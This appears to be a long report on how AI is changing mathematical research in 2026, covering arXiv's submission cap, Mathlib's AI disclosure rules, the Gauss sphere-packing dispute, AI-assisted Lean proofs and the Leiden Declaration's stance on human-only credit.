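Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at once, whether or not there is evidence of misconduct. Moderators used to restrict individual authors at their own discretion. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains on arXiv's behalf that there was once a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves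 its tools and works out good practice. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Dietterich told Gault (2026) of 404 Media that a relatively small share of authors were sending in many poor papers and taking up moderators' time, which delayed everyone else's work by days or weeks.

Co-authors can easily avoid the cap by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. The physicist Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland made the same criticism. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, has a somewhat looser limit of one paper a week. Its director, Philip Cohen, says there can be good reasons to post three papers at once, but that several in quick succession are often a sign of AI slop.

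Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the cap, arguing that the pace at which science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though people working with AI can get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi discloses at the start of the post that Claude organized the complaints into a first draft, and many papers disclose less about how they were written. The cap treats authors who disclose AI use the same as those who hide it, and rejected submissions count towards the limit of two. A mathematician who declares five AI-assisted theorems in a month can post two of them alone and has to find co-authors for the other three or wait, at some risk of losing priority.

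So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September. One month is little evidence, but the rise isn't surprising if most people were already posting no more than two papers a month. Later that month nearly 4,000 papers were waiting for release, and Sigurðsson acknowledged that the cap was also slowing down good ones. arXiv is testing language models to help with moderation, though Dietterich says they are still far from ready.

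## Lean and Mathlib: recording AI contributions to machine-checked proofs

arXiv's moderators look for invented references partly because they have no quick way to check a paper's mathematics. When a proof is written in Lean, a computer checks the mathematics, so readers don't have to trust the person or model that wrote it. People who work with Lean still ask contributors to disclose AI help, and some of them record AI systems as co-authors, which most publishers forbid.

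### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement, which is code that defines what the author wants to prove, and a proof, which is code that derives the statement from definitions and axioms. A small program called the kernel checks the derivation and accepts or rejects it. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and fill the gap later, so a finished proof must contain no sorrys.

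Authors usually build their statements from the definitions in Mathlib, the library of mathematics that volunteers maintain in Lean. Experts have vetted those definitions, which matters because the kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Lean blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code compiles, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement fails when a, b and c are all 0. Nobody could prove this false statement, but a mistake that made a theorem easier than intended could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

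The kernel can also have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits used one to get a very short false proof past Lean, as described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The usual protection is to export a proof and run it through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) announced that Lean would come with four more checkers. One, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent.

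De Moura, who created Lean, writes that Claude implemented the checker con-leche and proved it consistent under "heavy supervision" by the programmer Joachim Breitner. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) introduces it as a checker "that I had just created". Both are normal ways to talk about software, but someone compiling a list of contributors would get a different name from each.

### How Mathlib records who did what

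Each Mathlib file starts with a copyright notice and a line naming its authors. To change the library, a contributor opens a pull request, a set of proposed edits with a description that others can comment on. Automated tests check that the code compiles. Anyone may review the proposal, but only a maintainer can give final approval. The accepted change enters the project's history as a commit, which records who submitted it and when, and the reviewers' comments stay on the pull request's page.

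This record is much more detailed than a byline, since a reader can trace a single line of a proof to the commit that introduced it. Being named in a file also carries some say over it: under the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*, maintainers may close a purely stylistic change that the affected files' listed authors haven't approved. However, the history shows who submitted a line, not who thought of it. Unless the contributor mentions the model, a proof pasted from one looks the same there as a proof the contributor spent a week on.

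Mathlib's contribution guide has a section on AI, which doesn't ban it but asks people to consider whether they really need it. Contributors who use AI must name the tool in the pull request description and explain how they used it. They must be able to vouch for all the code and understand everything the AI wrote. The maintainers say that, as of March 2026, AI-written code falls short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and that meeting them takes someone who can write Lean by hand.

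Mathlib's requirement that contributors understand their code goes further than most journal rules. An author can take full responsibility for a paper under the ACM's policy, or agree to answer for one under the ICMJE's, without following every step. Mathlib's maintainers want contributors to be able to explain their code to a reviewer and change it on request.

Members of the community had argued over such a rule on the Lean Zulip, their chat forum, in September 2025. Michael Rothgang wanted to know about AI input because it changes what a reviewer should look for. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought that tagging AI use was irrelevant, and that maintainers could simply ban people who flooded them with poor code. Bryan Gin-ge Chen, a maintainer speaking only for himself, hoped that anyone who got significant help from a friend on a pull request would acknowledge it, and thought the same should apply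 to AI. The guide gives only Rothgang's reason, explaining that tools make different mistakes from humans, and does not justify the rule as a matter of credit.

### Naming an AI system as co-author

Git, the software that keeps a project's history, lets a submitter credit someone else by adding a line beginning "Co-authored-by" to the end of a commit message. GitHub, the website that hosts Mathlib, then lists that person or account beside the submitter.

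On 9 January 2026 Terence Tao started a thread, *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* (Tao 2026), asking how to record AI help in PrimeNumberTheorem+, a project that he and Alex Kontorovich lead to formalize results about prime numbers. He reasoned that labelling code as human-written or AI-generated would make it easier to sort for training future models, but worried that contributors would forget to add a disclosure sentence to each pull request.

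Pietro Monticone had already been keeping a detailed record of work with Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system. The record separated results that people had proved by hand from those that Aristotle had proved and people had then shortened. It also listed statements that Aristotle had shown to be false and people had corrected. Chris Henson recommended the co-author line, which Claude can add automatically and Mathlib contributors had added by hand for Aristotle. Monticone replied that he was adding Aristotle's GitHub account as a co-author too.

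Kontorovich then described using Claude in a browser to find theorem names and recall syntax, and copying the useful parts of its answers into the code editor. "Does that count as 'AI-generated', or is the resulting code still 'mine'?" he asked. Nobody in the thread answered. Andrew Peterson suggested a form asking every contributor about AI use, and a week later Eric Vergo posted a complete log of the session in which Claude Code wrote one of the project's proofs.

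Looking up a name or a piece of syntax is a kind of search, so the argument remains Kontorovich's. That would change if he had copied a proof whose strategy came from Claude, even a short one. The co-author line doesn't show this difference, because it lists Aristotle the same way whether Aristotle filled a trivial gap or found the main argument. Monticone's notes can show it, but they take more work. The line also depends on how people use a tool. Claude Code can sign its commits, but text copied from a browser carries no record of its source, so the history will undercount the way of working that Kontorovich described.

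Being a co-author here also means less than it does in a journal. The person who opened the pull request answers reviewers' questions and repairs the proof when Mathlib changes, while Aristotle is listed only as a contributor. This resembles Habgood-Coote's plan to separate contributors from guarantors, though the programmers arrived at it by using an existing GitHub feature.

### What reviewers need to know when the proof is correct

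In Buzzard's *Discussion* thread (2025), where Lean users debated AI-written proofs in November and December, Joseph Myers gave one reason a reviewer should care who wrote a proof that the kernel accepts. He said that people who build up Mathlib also build a shared understanding of why they chose its definitions and what patterns to expect in later proofs. An AI might write a thousand proofs on top of an awkward definition without flagging the problem, while a person who struggled through the first ten would probably go back and change the definition.

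In February 2026, after an AI system called Gauss had completed a large formalization about packing spheres, Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, looked through its new definitions. In Hariharan's *Discussion for Autoformalization* thread (2026), Birkbeck reported that Gauss had written one for a narrower class of groups than the version already in Mathlib. The definition was correct and sufficient for the proof, but accepting it would give the library two versions of one idea, and the newer one would be less useful.

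Reviewers also have to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem, and AI has made this harder by producing so much code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could wrongly assume that a computer had checked the main result.

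The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

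In the November 2025 thread, Kim Morrison had proposed a rule to make such checks manageable. An AI-generated project wouldn't count unless its main statement was in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, with the proof elsewhere. A reviewer could then read one short file and ignore thousands of others. The rule works only for theorems whose definitions are already in Mathlib, and Morrison expected people to add any missing definitions before asking anyone to look at the proof.

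The thread had started with a stricter proposal from Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, that mathematicians accept AI-generated text as a proof only if it comes with a formal version and an explanation in ordinary language. Riehl admitted that this was a higher standard than people apply to each other, but argued that there is more evidence for a human proof than appears on the page. Its author can usually fill in a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof has a mistake. Tao added that people learn from failed attempts while searching for a proof, and that some of what they learn shows in the write-up. A model's proof may be correct without containing any of that insight.

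Timothy Chow objected that there is no clear line between human and AI proofs. Doron Zeilberger has long published with a computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad, as co-author, and Chow asked whether Ekhad's papers would no longer count as proofs. He also predicted that most people would lie about using a language model if admitting it meant months of work with a proof assistant. Jason Rute had met a mathematician with a PhD who got a key thesis idea from a language model and didn't want to admit it.

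Chow's argument depends on how hard formalization is, and formalization became easier within a year. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Requiring a formal proof would now punish honest authors much less, at least in fields that Mathlib covers well.

But easier formalization means more code for volunteers to read. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025 and around 3,000 a year later, according to the contribution guide and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, says the library doesn't accept reviews by AI, and that reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-generated code because most of it is poor. Disclosing AI use helps reviewers decide how to spend their time,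 but it may also push an honest contributor's work down the queue, which gives people a reason not to disclose it.

Morrison and Johan Commelin have suggested a separate library called "merely true", which would accept AI proofs that pass automatic checks, without human review. Contributors would need an account with an identifiable owner. Unlike in Mathlib, authors would have no say over their files, and anyone could rewrite or delete anyone else's material. The blogger thequantummilkman, who quotes the proposal in full in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, worries that AI start-ups may prefer private collections, where they can claim full credit for their results.

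### A company's AI finishes a volunteer project

Gauss, which belongs to a start-up called Math, Inc., completed the formal sphere-packing proof that volunteers had been working on for nearly two years. In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, and Maryna Viazovska of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) began to formalize Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Viazovska had won a Fields Medal in 2022. The group wanted to understand the proof better, though nobody doubted it, and to build a library that others could use. They wrote a blueprint, a plan that breaks the proof into small tasks, and opened the project to the public in June 2025.

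When Math, Inc. contacted the project that autumn, Gauss had already filled 30 of the project's gaps. The company contributed some of the results and then went silent. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the company's chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh on 30 January 2026 and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension eight first, and Han replied that Gauss had finished it, a task that had taken five days.

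"It was our project," Hariharan told Scientific American in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*. The volunteers had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that the company had not fully considered the consequences and that he understood why it appeared to have kept its progress secret.

After the volunteers had checked the code, they and the company announced the result together in February. Math, Inc. (2026) thanked five of the project's leaders by name in its own announcement. An April paper, Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues' *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026), has seven authors, six from the project plus Poiroux. Gauss isn't an author, but the abstract credits it with the final stages of the verification. The paper also states that people wrote the code for the main definitions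 before Gauss ran, and that Gauss built directly on their code and blueprint.

This is more than most disputes over AI contributions have produced so far, but outsiders still can't check who did what after Gauss started, because the company keeps the record. Eric Wieser asked Poiroux for a project history that separated Gauss's changes from the ones Poiroux had made by hand when combining versions. Poiroux identified the version Gauss had started from but said he couldn't share more. When questioned, he said that nobody had given Gauss mathematical hints, and that people had asked it to move the code to a newer version of Lean and reorganize the files.

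The accounts of Gauss's role also differ. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* describes it as helping with certain intermediate steps, while Han claimed that it had finished the job. By October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were writing in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that Math, Inc. had "tried to hijack" the project. They thought it had contributed nothing to mathematics beyond showing what the technology could do. They reported that the volunteers had thrown away Gauss's code because it was harder to clean up than to replace.

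Jeremy Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral adviser, so this isn't a neutral account. But Poiroux and coauthors had already reported in the April paper that generating the proof was easier than cleaning up the code. If the volunteers finish their own version, its commit history will name the people who wrote it. Gauss's priority will be recorded mainly in the April paper and in the archived pull request that contains its code.

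Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had done it in 11 days. In *FLT* (2026), a post on Xena, he congratulated the company and wondered whether it had spent more than his grant. The episode caused less trouble over credit than sphere packing did, perhaps because Anthropic didn't finish Buzzard's project. Its agents formalized a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument, while Buzzard is working on a more modern proof. He had also promised his funder contributions to Mathlib and a guide for exploring the proof. Anthropic has supplied neither, and none of its 13 million lines can enter Mathlib as they stand.

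### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the only accompanying text was a four-page note. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The Mathlib Initiative endorsed this statement and has also backed the Leiden Declaration's view that credit belongs to humans.

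They relied on the four tests from Buzzard's post of the week before. The statement had to be right, and here it was Mathlib's own, which says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. The code also had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. To make sure that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's exact statement, volunteers put the statement in a file that relied only on Mathlib, much as Morrison had proposed a year earlier. Two independent programs then confirmed that the two statements matched.

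Finally, the derivation itself had to be valid. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists checks he ran with Claude Code on the proof's 175,187 modules. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Alpöge's code ran on Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the bug Trail of Bits had exploited, so passing the official kernel's check wasn't enough. Several other checkers, including con-leche, also accepted the proof.

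Together these tests leave no reasonable doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't show who thought of the proof. The communities congratulated Alpöge and didn't mention Claude, although Alpöge wrote in his note that he worked with it, and Breitner calls the proof "AI-written".

The tests also can't show which earlier work the ideas came from. Lean tracks logical dependence exactly, so anyone can list the Mathlib results that the proof uses. But if a model took a strategy from a published paper and wrote out every step itself, the code would compile without citing that paper. Buzzard could tell that Anthropic's Fermat proof followed the 1995 account because he knew the literature. For a new argument, someone would have to understand the proof and then compare it with earlier work.

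Nobody needed to understand the proof to certify it. The communities ended their statement by looking forward to the work of explaining the proof's new ideas. In February, David Renshaw had suggested similar work for the sphere-packing code, modeled on expert commentaries on the chess games of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

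## The Leiden Declaration: credit reserved for humans

Journals refuse to list an AI system as an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. In June 2026, a group of mathematicians and other scholars asked mathematicians to go further and give AI systems no credit at all. Their text, the Leiden Declaration (2026), addresses the whole profession rather than one journal's authors. It contains no penalties, so it depends on mathematicians agreeing with it. Many do, though its passage on authorship soon became its most disputed part.

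### From a workshop to 4,445 signatures

The declaration grew out of a workshop held in Leiden, the Netherlands, on 15–19 September 2025. According to the Lorentz Center's *Mechanization and Mathematical Research*, the organizers wanted mathematicians to take a deliberate part in shaping how technology changes their field. About 60 people from 10 countries attended, including philosophers, historians, social scientists and people who had worked in industry or government.

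Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then convened a working group of sixteen, including the mathematicians Michael Harris and Johannes Schmitt, to write a joint statement. They worked on it for eight months and took comments from other mathematicians on an early draft. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that no other text so short had involved so much debate. The group published the statement on 2 June 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI announced that its model had settled the unit distance problem.

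The Leiden Declaration makes 23 recommendations: eleven for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organizations and funders, and four for policymakers. Separately, it asks mathematicians and AI companies that work together to follow the same standards.

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which runs the field's main congress, endorsed the declaration the day it came out. Sorger (2026), the union's secretary general, wrote in *IMU News 137* that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. *Nature* endorsed it in an editorial on 18 June, according to the Leiden Declaration's *News* page. The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and a Carnegie Mellon institute for computer-aided reasoning, which Jeremy Avigad directs, also supported it. The European Mathematical Society's executive committee decided not to. In its *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence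 and Mathematics* (2026), the society called the text valuable but said that its members' views varied widely and that the discussion should pay more attention to the opportunities AI may create.

Only individuals can sign the Leiden Declaration, according to its *About this website* page, so these institutions don't add to the total. The count had passed 2,300 when Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* appeared, and the declaration's own page later showed 4,445. Harris looked through the list on 31 July and found nobody who gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an affiliation, though several people from Axiom and one from Harmonic had signed. A signature covers the whole document, and Harris assumes that most signers agree with most of it, so the total doesn't show how many of them would deny credit to an AI.

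### What the declaration asks of authors

The working group began with a list of values it wanted mathematicians to preserve. One is that results "are attributable to specific authors", who take credit for finding them and responsibility for their correctness. The group adds that the field's hopes of rewarding merit depend on this. Four of the recommendations to individuals apply this value to AI.

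Authors should disclose their tools in a separate section of the paper, headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure". Mathematicians had almost no convention for this when arXiv adopted its AI policy in 2023. The section should cover proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models. If authors include it in every paper, a mention of AI there will look less like an admission of wrongdoing.

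The heading also covers computational resources, which bear on credit because a proof that came from one question to a chatbot may look the same on the page as one that came from thousands of attempts under expert guidance. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at the IMU's congress in July, complains that announcements of AI results often leave out how many attempts the system made, how much people helped and how much computing it took.

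The group left the section's form open, so authors can write almost anything in it. Tao's note on his own paper lists four tasks: searching the literature, drawing diagrams, autocompleting text and turning slides into an article. That is enough for an essay, but a research paper needs to explain where its ideas came from. In an online chat about category theory, Roberts and Baez (2026) discuss a new paper on sphere packing that does this, and Baez was pleased to see it follow the declaration. Its "Statement on AI use" opens with the approach that the first two authors developed and the earlier mathematicians' methods they combined, so readers learn what people did before they learn what the tools did.

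The Leiden Declaration says responsibility stays "exclusively with the human authors". It applies this to mathematical correctness, as the ACM and arXiv do, and also to whether the citations are complete. An author who checks every line of a model's proof is therefore still responsible for looking for earlier work.

Under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship", the Leiden Declaration recommends that credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans in the mathematical community, not to automated systems. It adds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

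Language models often reproduce ideas from published papers without citing them, so the group recommends that authors search for and credit the sources that made a result possible. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) counts this among the declaration's most significant norms for work with such models, along with always disclosing their use and supplying formal proofs where feasible.

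Authors who search for an idea's source and find nothing should say so in the paper. None of the journal policies covers this case, and readers may otherwise take a missing reference to mean that the idea is new. Mentioning the failed search also invites readers who know the source to come forward.

The group doesn't specify how hard authors should look for earlier versions of an idea. Tracing an idea can take longer than checking it, since the earlier version may be in another field under another name. An author who spent ten minutes on a search engine could write the same statement as one who asked five experts, so the statement would be more useful if it described the search.

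### The reasons for keeping credit human

The main steps of the working group's argument for human-only credit are spread across its values and its list of threats.

Mathematicians earn credit for a theorem partly by taking responsibility for it, which a model can't do. Journals make this argument about authorship, and the group extends it to credit in general.

The group also objects to portraying AI as working alone. Companies train models on papers by generations of mathematicians and on formal libraries such as Mathlib. Other mathematicians set the problem, developed the definitions and explained why the answer would matter. A press release announcing that a model solved a famous problem leaves all of these people out, and the group warns that such reports undervalue the earlier human work that made the tools possible. Sorger also objects when companies present results as if a model had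 produced them by itself. Ochigame considers the use of mathematicians' work a matter of consent, because many of them never intended to contribute to AI and nobody asked them.

Recognition also determines who gets posts and grants, and the group says that disruption to this system will often hurt students and early-career researchers most. A model doesn't need a post, so credit given to it mainly advertises the company that owns it. The Leiden Declaration objects to companies using mathematics to advertise themselves.

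The argument about collective work is the most original of these, but it doesn't directly imply that authors must be human. Every theorem rests on collective work, and mathematicians who learn from other people's papers still receive credit for the step they add. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who attended the workshop, observes in his blog post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that authors are usually delighted when another mathematician learns from their articles, and asks what right a machine violates by doing the same.

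One answer is that human readers give something back by citing the papers they learned from, refereeing new ones and teaching students, while a model may output an idea without its source. That is a good reason to require attribution, but a weaker one for saying that a human found the new step.

The "specific authors" in the group's list of values are also in some tension with the "collective human labor" in its recommendation. If a model's proof draws on the work of thousands of mathematicians, the person who typed the question has little more claim to it than the rest. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, identifies the passage on specific authors as one of two questions that the text leaves open. The group tells mathematicians whom not to credit, but it doesn't say which human should get the credit when nobody supplied the main idea.

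### Harris's view that authorship is a political choice

Harris fully supports human-only authorship but denies that anyone can prove it correct, because he regards authorship as a social convention. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, he cites the physicists' changing byline rules and the philosopher Michel Foucault's essay "What Is an Author?", which treats the author as a historical invention.

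Harris uses "political" in Aristotle's sense, meaning concerned with the common good of a community, not partisan. The declaration's signers had reasons, but these started from values they were attached to. He sees in the technology industry a hope for a mathematics without mathematicians, which he regards as equally political. Those who want AI authors should therefore try to persuade editorial boards.

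He does offer his own argument, which he calls beside the point, that only something that intends to be an author should count as one. If a huge pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he says, nobody would call the pile an author. On responsibility, he says that courts spent decades on the gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and nobody proposed blaming the tank. In the comments on Silicon Reckoner, he added that the train from New York to Philadelphia did most of the work of his journey, but no one thought he should pay his fare to the train.

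The comparison with the blocks is the weakest of these because the blocks fell by accident, whereas a model that tries an argument, finds the gap and repairs it at least behaves as if it had a goal. His opponents would dispute that this amounts to an intention.

One commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that whether a robot can fall is not a political choice, even though nobody applied the word "fall" to robots before they existed. By the same reasoning, the commenter said, it would be illogical to deny authorship to an AI that proved a theorem by itself and wrote an original paper about it. The commenter also thought Harris was inconsistent to say that reasoning couldn't settle the meaning of "author" and then reason about intentions. Harris replied that he could report how differently people have analysed the word and still give his own opinion.

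The comparison with falling doesn't work because "author" covers several things in research, namely having the idea, writing the text, answering for mistakes and collecting the reward. One person, or a few people together, usually did all four, so nobody had to decide which was essential. A model can have ideas and write text but can't answer for mistakes. Past usage doesn't settle whether that makes it an author, so Harris is right that mathematicians have to choose.

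But they can choose only who signs and who gets the rewards. An editorial board can't decide whether a model found a particular construction, because that is a question of fact. A profession that keeps models off its bylines therefore depends heavily on the disclosure section to show where the main idea came from, because the byline no longer will.

### Mathematicians who declined to sign

Gowers had not signed when he published his post in July, although he agreed with almost all of the recommendations to individuals and was glad the declaration existed. His main doubt was about the humanity of authorship. He imagined an AI that reads the literature, picks its own problems, solves many of them and turns the solutions into formal proofs. He argued that people could then claim no credit for the results and would bear no responsibility for them. Mathematicians would have to decide whether such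 results threatened their values merely because no person owned the results.

Gowers thinks the unit distance problem is already one case in which no human should get credit for a solution, and none has. An OpenAI model produced the proof, although it used deep mathematics that people had developed, and several mathematicians did what Gowers calls a wonderful job of explaining it.

Harris reports that Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing with the help of computers, declined to sign on the same grounds. In Harris's account, both men regard the AI as the legitimate author of the unit distance result. Gowers is more cautious in his own post, where he rejects human credit for the solution but never asks journals to list a model as an author. A commenter on Harris's post saw no sign that Gowers opposed limiting journal authorship to humans.

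The declaration's sentence on credit has two possible readings. It may mean only that nobody should credit a machine. The mathematicians who explained the unit distance proof would then get credit for explaining it, and nobody would get credit for finding it. Gowers could probably accept that. The sentence may instead mean that a human must be named as the discoverer, which would require a false statement about this proof. OpenAI made much the same objection when it commented on the declaration in August. The first reading is easier to defend and fits the group's demand for disclosure, but it means accepting theorems without credited discoverers, which is hard to reconcile with the value that results belong to specific authors.

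Gowers goes too far when he says there would be nothing to take responsibility for. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the paper credits earlier work. The declaration treats credit and responsibility as a pair, and its critics are most persuasive about cases like his, where people would still have plenty to answer for but could take credit for very little of the discovery.

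He is less worried than the working group about losing ownership of theorems. He points out that most stars aren't named after astronomers, and that people might get used to theorems that aren't associated with mathematicians. He worries more about losing the shared expertise that lets anyone understand the literature, and thinks mathematicians may have to care less about ownership to preserve that expertise. The working group's position implies the opposite, that recognition helps keep people in the field long enough to become experts. Nobody yet knows whether students would spend ten years learning a subject if no results would carry their names.

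Another commenter thought OpenAI's August results had already made the declaration's demand for human authorship obsolete. Harris called authorship the "first really controversial point" in the text and said its authors had begun to discuss a joint response.

### Citations buried under AI proofs

The attribution rule has a different problem, even if every author follows it. The mathematician David Bachman agrees with the working group that credit matters. A theorem may take years and earn its author a single line on a CV, and the benefits come later, when others cite it. But he points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians normally cite only the results they use directly, not the results on which those depend.

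Suppose a mathematician spends three years proving a lemma, and a model uses it to prove a theorem. The paper presenting the theorem cites the lemma. A year later another model builds on the theorem, and the resulting paper cites only the theorem. After two or three more rounds, no current paper mentions the mathematician, although everyone has followed the rules. Bachman expects AI-generated proofs to multiply faster than human ones, putting more and more of these steps between human work and current papers. He can't see how any of the declaration's recommendations would prevent this. The duty to look for sources applies to ideas that a model used without naming where they came from, but here each paper has cited its direct sources.

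Old results have always dropped out of reference lists, and few people mind that papers no longer cite the inventors of calculus. But as AI builds new proofs on a result, papers could stop citing it within months, before a hiring committee has looked at its citation count. When people wrote all the later work, each new paper earned credit for its own authors even as it displaced earlier ones, whereas a series of AI proofs can displace earlier authors without anyone new getting credit.

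Lean tracks what a formal proof depends on, so a program could recover some of the lost names from Mathlib's files. For a long proof, the list might include thousands of people and bring each of them little credit. It would still leave out people whose strategies a model had used.

Bachman is willing to accept that individuals may get less credit. He argues that if proven mathematics belongs to all of humanity, then using all of it to build systems that find more is an advance. He contrasts this with the declaration's advice on choosing tools, which suggests that preserving its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". He thinks the working group is protecting the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that mathematicians would do better to invent new forms of recognition and new expectations for attribution.

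Gowers is also relaxed about the long run. He wants people to make an effort now to credit the ideas an AI may have used, but he expects this to matter less as ownership of results breaks down, and he thinks models may get better at revealing their sources. These long-run changes would do little to help a mathematician who will apply for jobs next year.

The declaration also asks mathematical organizations to write their own rules on attribution, which leaves room for a remedy. They could require anyone who cites an AI-generated theorem to also cite the main human results it rests on. Reference lists would be longer, and authors would need to know what those results are, which they could find out only if the people who published the theorem had recorded its sources.

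## Who signs a paper whose ideas came from a model

The Leiden Declaration doesn't bind the companies that build the models, and in 2026 those companies chose their own bylines for the mathematical results they published. OpenAI signs as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Some researchers outside the companies sign alone and tell readers that a model had the main ideas. In each case people often did much the same work, mainly checking the answer and writing it up, but they disagree about whether that makes them authors.

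### OpenAI signs as a company

The paper in which OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 lists only "OpenAI" in its byline, though people contributed to the work. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI researchers gave the conjecture to an internal model trained for general reasoning and asked whether Erdős was right. After hundreds of pages of calculation, the model produced a counterexample. The company then asked outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt, Will Sawin and Timothy Gowers, to check the proof, and they gave their views in a companion paper. They saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't trace exactly how it reached the idea.

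Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, named the OpenAI employees who had prompted the model and checked its proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, then contacted the blog to object. Fortnow reports there that Bubeck said the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out "people at the end of the funnel".

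One of Fortnow's readers thought the author should be whoever gave the prompt, just as someone who runs a simulation signs the paper about it. Another replied that, according to OpenAI's paper, an AI had written the prompt too. The employee who started that process probably contributed far less to the proof than the people who trained the model.

Fortnow accepts Bubeck's reasoning for this paper. He compares the paper to the ATLAS paper on the Higgs boson, which has only "ATLAS Collaboration" in the author line and names nearly 3,000 people at the end. He thinks that if OpenAI publishes its paper formally, it should also list everyone who worked on the model and name at least one corresponding author. He would leave out the mathematicians whose papers went into the training data, because researchers cite the work they rely on rather than making its authors coauthors.

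A less friendly commenter called the reason for leaving out names an excuse, since plenty of papers with many authors list them all, and attributed the omission to marketing before a stock market listing. The commenter gave no evidence for that motive, but the size of the team is a reason to print a long list of names and doesn't explain leaving them all out.

COPE's reasons for excluding AI tools don't rule out OpenAI's byline, because a company has legal standing and can take responsibility, but the ACM's ban on collective authorship does. A company byline also fits awkwardly with how mathematicians work together. Shortly after the announcement, Sawin found a better bound and published it in a single-author paper. Researchers often merge two papers like these, and Fortnow could think of no better byline for the combined paper than Sawin and OpenAI.

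### Anthropic names Claude as the author

Anthropic soon announced its own disproof of the conjecture, with a weaker bound than Sawin's, and a commenter on Fortnow's post remarked that "now we have 'Claude' as an author". In August the company announced a paper on the zeta function, which it described as written by an unreleased research version of Claude. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reports that the team had told the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and that it quickly gave up and turned to a related question, what share of the function's zeros mathematicians can prove to lie where Riemann predicted. Mathematicians had proved this for 41.6% of the zeros, and Claude's paper raised the figure to 67.2%.

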